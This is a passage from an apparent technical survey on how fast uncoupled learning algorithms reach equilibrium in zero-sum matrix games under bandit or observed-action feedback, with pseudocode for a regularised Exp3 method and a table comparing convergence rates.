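When player 2 reaches equilibrium at $d=0$, both actions win half the time, so player 1's results contain no information about $\theta$ and player 1 stops learning.

Learning is possible but slow near equilibrium. Top's probability of winning differs by $4d\theta$ between the two signs of $\theta$. For $\theta=\pm0.05$, player 1 needs about 100 draws of Top to get a standard error of half this difference when $d=0.5$, 10,000 when $d=0.05$ and a million when $d=0.005$.

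Suppose a method guarantees a gap of order $t^{-r}$ in every round. Player 2's deviation $d_t$ can then be at most of order $t^{-r}$, since the gap is at least $|d_t|/3$ when $\theta=0$. Player 1 can determine the sign of $\theta$ only once $\theta^2\sum_t d_t^2$ reaches a constant, and $\sum_t d_t^2$ is at most of order $T^{1-2r}$ after $T$ rounds. Player 1 therefore can't determine the sign if $|\theta|$ is smaller than about $T^{r-1/2}$, and a wrong guess gives a gap of at least $|\theta|/2$. The guarantee thus requires $T^{r-1/2}$ to be at most of order $T^{-r}$, so $r\le 1/4$.

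If only the average gap has to be small, player 2 can make occasional large deviations, which reveal more than constant small ones with the same average. The limit on the rate then improves to $T^{-1/3}$. The constants in the theorem are small (about $1/236$ for the root-mean-square gap), so the theorem limits the rate but constrains short runs very little.

### Methods for players who see only their own payoffs

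Cai, Luo and colleagues adapted their averaging method to bandit feedback by holding the strategies fixed in phases. In phase $n$, which lasts on the order of $Kn^4$ rounds, the players mix the average strategy with a share $1/n$ of uniform exploration. They draw each action at least about $n^3$ times, so the error in its estimated payoff is of order $n^{-3/2}$. Recovering the unseen payoff vector multiplies this error by $n$. Only the squares of the resulting errors enter the regret bound, and the sum of these squares grows like $\ln n$. The gap in phase $n$ is therefore of order $1/n$, up to logarithms. Since the first $n$ phases last about $n^5$ rounds, the gap shrinks like $T^{-1/5}$. This improved on earlier rates of $T^{-1/8}$ with high probability and $T^{-1/6}$ on average. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (Dong, Wang and Yu, 2024) had obtained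 $T^{-1/4}$ for the divergence, but Fiegel and colleagues calculate that this implies only $T^{-1/8}$ for the gap.

**Explore or exploit together.** The first method of Fiegel and colleagues that reaches $T^{-1/4}$ has the players learn in only a few rounds:

1. Before play, both players receive the same random number $r$ between 0 and 1.
2. In round $t$, both compute the whole-number part of $r + \sum_{s\le t}s^{-1/2}$.
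3. If it has gone up since the previous round, both explore, which means that they play one round of Exp3-IX against each other and update their scores.
4. Otherwise both play the average of their Exp3-IX strategies so far and learn nothing.

The players explore in round $t$ with probability $t^{-1/2}$, which adds at most $t^{-1/2}$ to the average squared gap. After $T$ rounds they have made about $2\sqrt T$ updates, and the squared gap of their averages is of order $1/\sqrt T$. This is slow. For ten actions, the bound on the average gap of Exp3-IX was 0.32 after 10,000 rounds, but here the players need 25 million rounds to make 10,000 updates. They use a common random number because Exp3-IX requires both of them to explore in the same rounds.

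**Regularised Exp3.** The second method keeps no averages and adds the entropy penalty to Exp3. Each player runs this program:

```
Given: K actions, planned number of rounds T
τ ← (2K/T)^(1/4) / √(ln K),   Y[1..K] ← 0

In round t:
1.  γ ← 2 / (τ · (t + 1))
2.  for each action a:   Y[a] ← (1 − γτ) · Y[a]
3.  x ← logit map of Y
4.  draw b with probabilities x, play b and observe the payoff u
5.  Y[b] ← Y[b] − γ · (1 − u) / x[b]
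```

Unrolling lines 2 and 5 shows that an action's score after round $t$ is $-1/\tau$ times a weighted average of its loss estimates, with round $s$ weighted in proportion to $s$. The averaging reduces noise. The expected divergence from the penalised equilibrium is at most $4K/(\tau^2t)$, so the distance to it shrinks like $1/(\tau\sqrt t)$. The penalty adds a bias of order $\tau$. Taking $\tau$ of order $T^{-1/4}$ balances these two terms and makes the gap in the last round of order $T^{-1/4}$ as well. For ten actions, the bound on the root-mean-square gap is 0.61 after a million rounds and 0.19 after 100 million.

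Because $\tau$ depends on $T$, earlier rounds have a weaker guarantee. To cover all rounds, the players can start a new copy of the algorithm with a longer horizon and shift gradually from the old copy to the new one, but they again need a common random number to switch together. Fiegel and colleagues also tried to shrink $\tau$ within one run but couldn't prove convergence. The penalised equilibrium sometimes approaches the true one too slowly when an equilibrium strategy leaves out some actions.

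**A logarithmic penalty.** Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, removed both requirements by replacing the entropy with $\sum_a\log x_a$, in the update as well as in the bonus. With the importance-weighted loss estimate $\hat\ell_a$, each player updates

$$\frac1{x_a(t+1)} = \frac{1-\gamma_t\tau_t}{x_a(t)} + \gamma_t\,\hat\ell_a(t) + \lambda,$$

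where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The inverse probabilities now act as fading scores. The step is proportional to $t^{-3/4}$ and the penalty to $t^{-1/4}\log t$, both with a delayed start.

Drawing action $b$ adds at most $\gamma_t/x_b$ to $1/x_b$, so $1/x_b$ grows by a factor of at most $1+\gamma_t$, however rare the action was. In exponential weights, the same draw can divide the action's odds by $e^{\gamma_t/x_b}$. Limiting the effect of each draw yields a guarantee that holds with high probability for all rounds at once. The proof also measures how far the current penalised payoffs are from satisfying the equilibrium conditions, instead of the distance to a penalised equilibrium, which moves as $\tau_t$ shrinks. Fiegel and colleagues expect the unspecified constants in the guarantee to be large in theory but conjecture that they are reasonable in practice.

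Some papers use "bandit feedback" for a stronger signal. In Maiti, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics*, a player sees the expected payoff of the two mixed strategies, without the noise from sampling actions. The rate is also $T^{-1/4}$, but the two results aren't directly comparable.

### Seeing the opponent's actions

The lower bound no longer holds if player 1 can see whether player 2 chose Left or Right. Top wins with probability $\tfrac13+\theta$ against Left and $\tfrac23-\theta$ against Right, so player 1 can estimate $\theta$ from each column separately, even when player 2 mixes evenly, which would hide $\theta$ if player 1 couldn't see the column.

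In larger games the players still have to reach every relevant cell of the table. If both explore with probability $\varepsilon$, a cell reached only by joint exploration gets about $\varepsilon^2T/K^2$ visits, so its estimate has an error of about $K/(\varepsilon\sqrt T)$. Balancing this error against the loss from exploring, of order $\varepsilon$, again gives a gap of order $\sqrt K\,T^{-1/4}$. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this rate for such naive exploration in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*. Dropping actions that look bad doesn't work either. To check whether a pair of actions is an equilibrium, the players must see what each could gain by deviating, and that may require playing pairs that are far from equilibrium.

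Hait and colleagues instead use periods that double in length. At the start of each period, both players use data from the previous period to estimate the payoff table, solve the estimated game with a logarithmic penalty, and keep the solution until the period ends. Because of the penalty, they play unpromising actions rarely but never drop them. The gap shrinks like $K^2/\sqrt t$, up to logarithmic factors.

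Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, returns to exponential weights and to playing an average. Each player updates an internal strategy $z_i$ but draws actions from an average $x_i$. The players want to know how $z_1$ does against $z_2$, but their payoffs come from $x_1$ against $x_2$. Player 1 sees the action $b$ that player 2 drew, so it can correct for the difference by multiplying its loss by $z_{2b}/x_{2b}$. Large ratios would make the estimates noisy, so the players give such rounds less weight in the average and lower the internal probabilities of the actions responsible. Implicit exploration limits the remaining noise. The algorithm works in phases, each of which halves the guaranteed gap, and reaches a gap of order $\sqrt{K/t}$, up to logarithms. This matches the lower bound in both $K$ and $t$.

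The table lists the guarantees, leaving out logarithms. Zhang worked out the dependence on $K$ for the 2026 method with the logarithmic penalty.

| Method | Opponent's actions | Gap in round $t$ | Common random number | Known $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging in phases, Cai, Luo and colleagues | hidden | $(K/t)^{1/5}$ | no | no |
| Explore or exploit, Fiegel and colleagues | hidden | $\sqrt K\,t^{-1/4}$, root mean square | yes | no |
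| Regularised Exp3, Fiegel and colleagues | hidden | $(K/T)^{1/4}$ in round $T$, root mean square | no | yes |
| Regularised Exp3 with overlapping copies | hidden | $(K/t)^{1/4}$, root mean square | yes | no |
| Logarithmic penalty, Fiegel and colleagues | hidden | $K^2t^{-1/4}$ | no | no |
| Estimated table, Hait and colleagues | seen | $K^2t^{-1/2}$ | no | no |
| Corrected exponential weights, Zhang | seen | $(K/t)^{1/2}$ | no | no |

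A program that simulates both players records both actions, so it can use the last two methods. The other methods are for separate players, such as bidders who never learn their rivals' bids.
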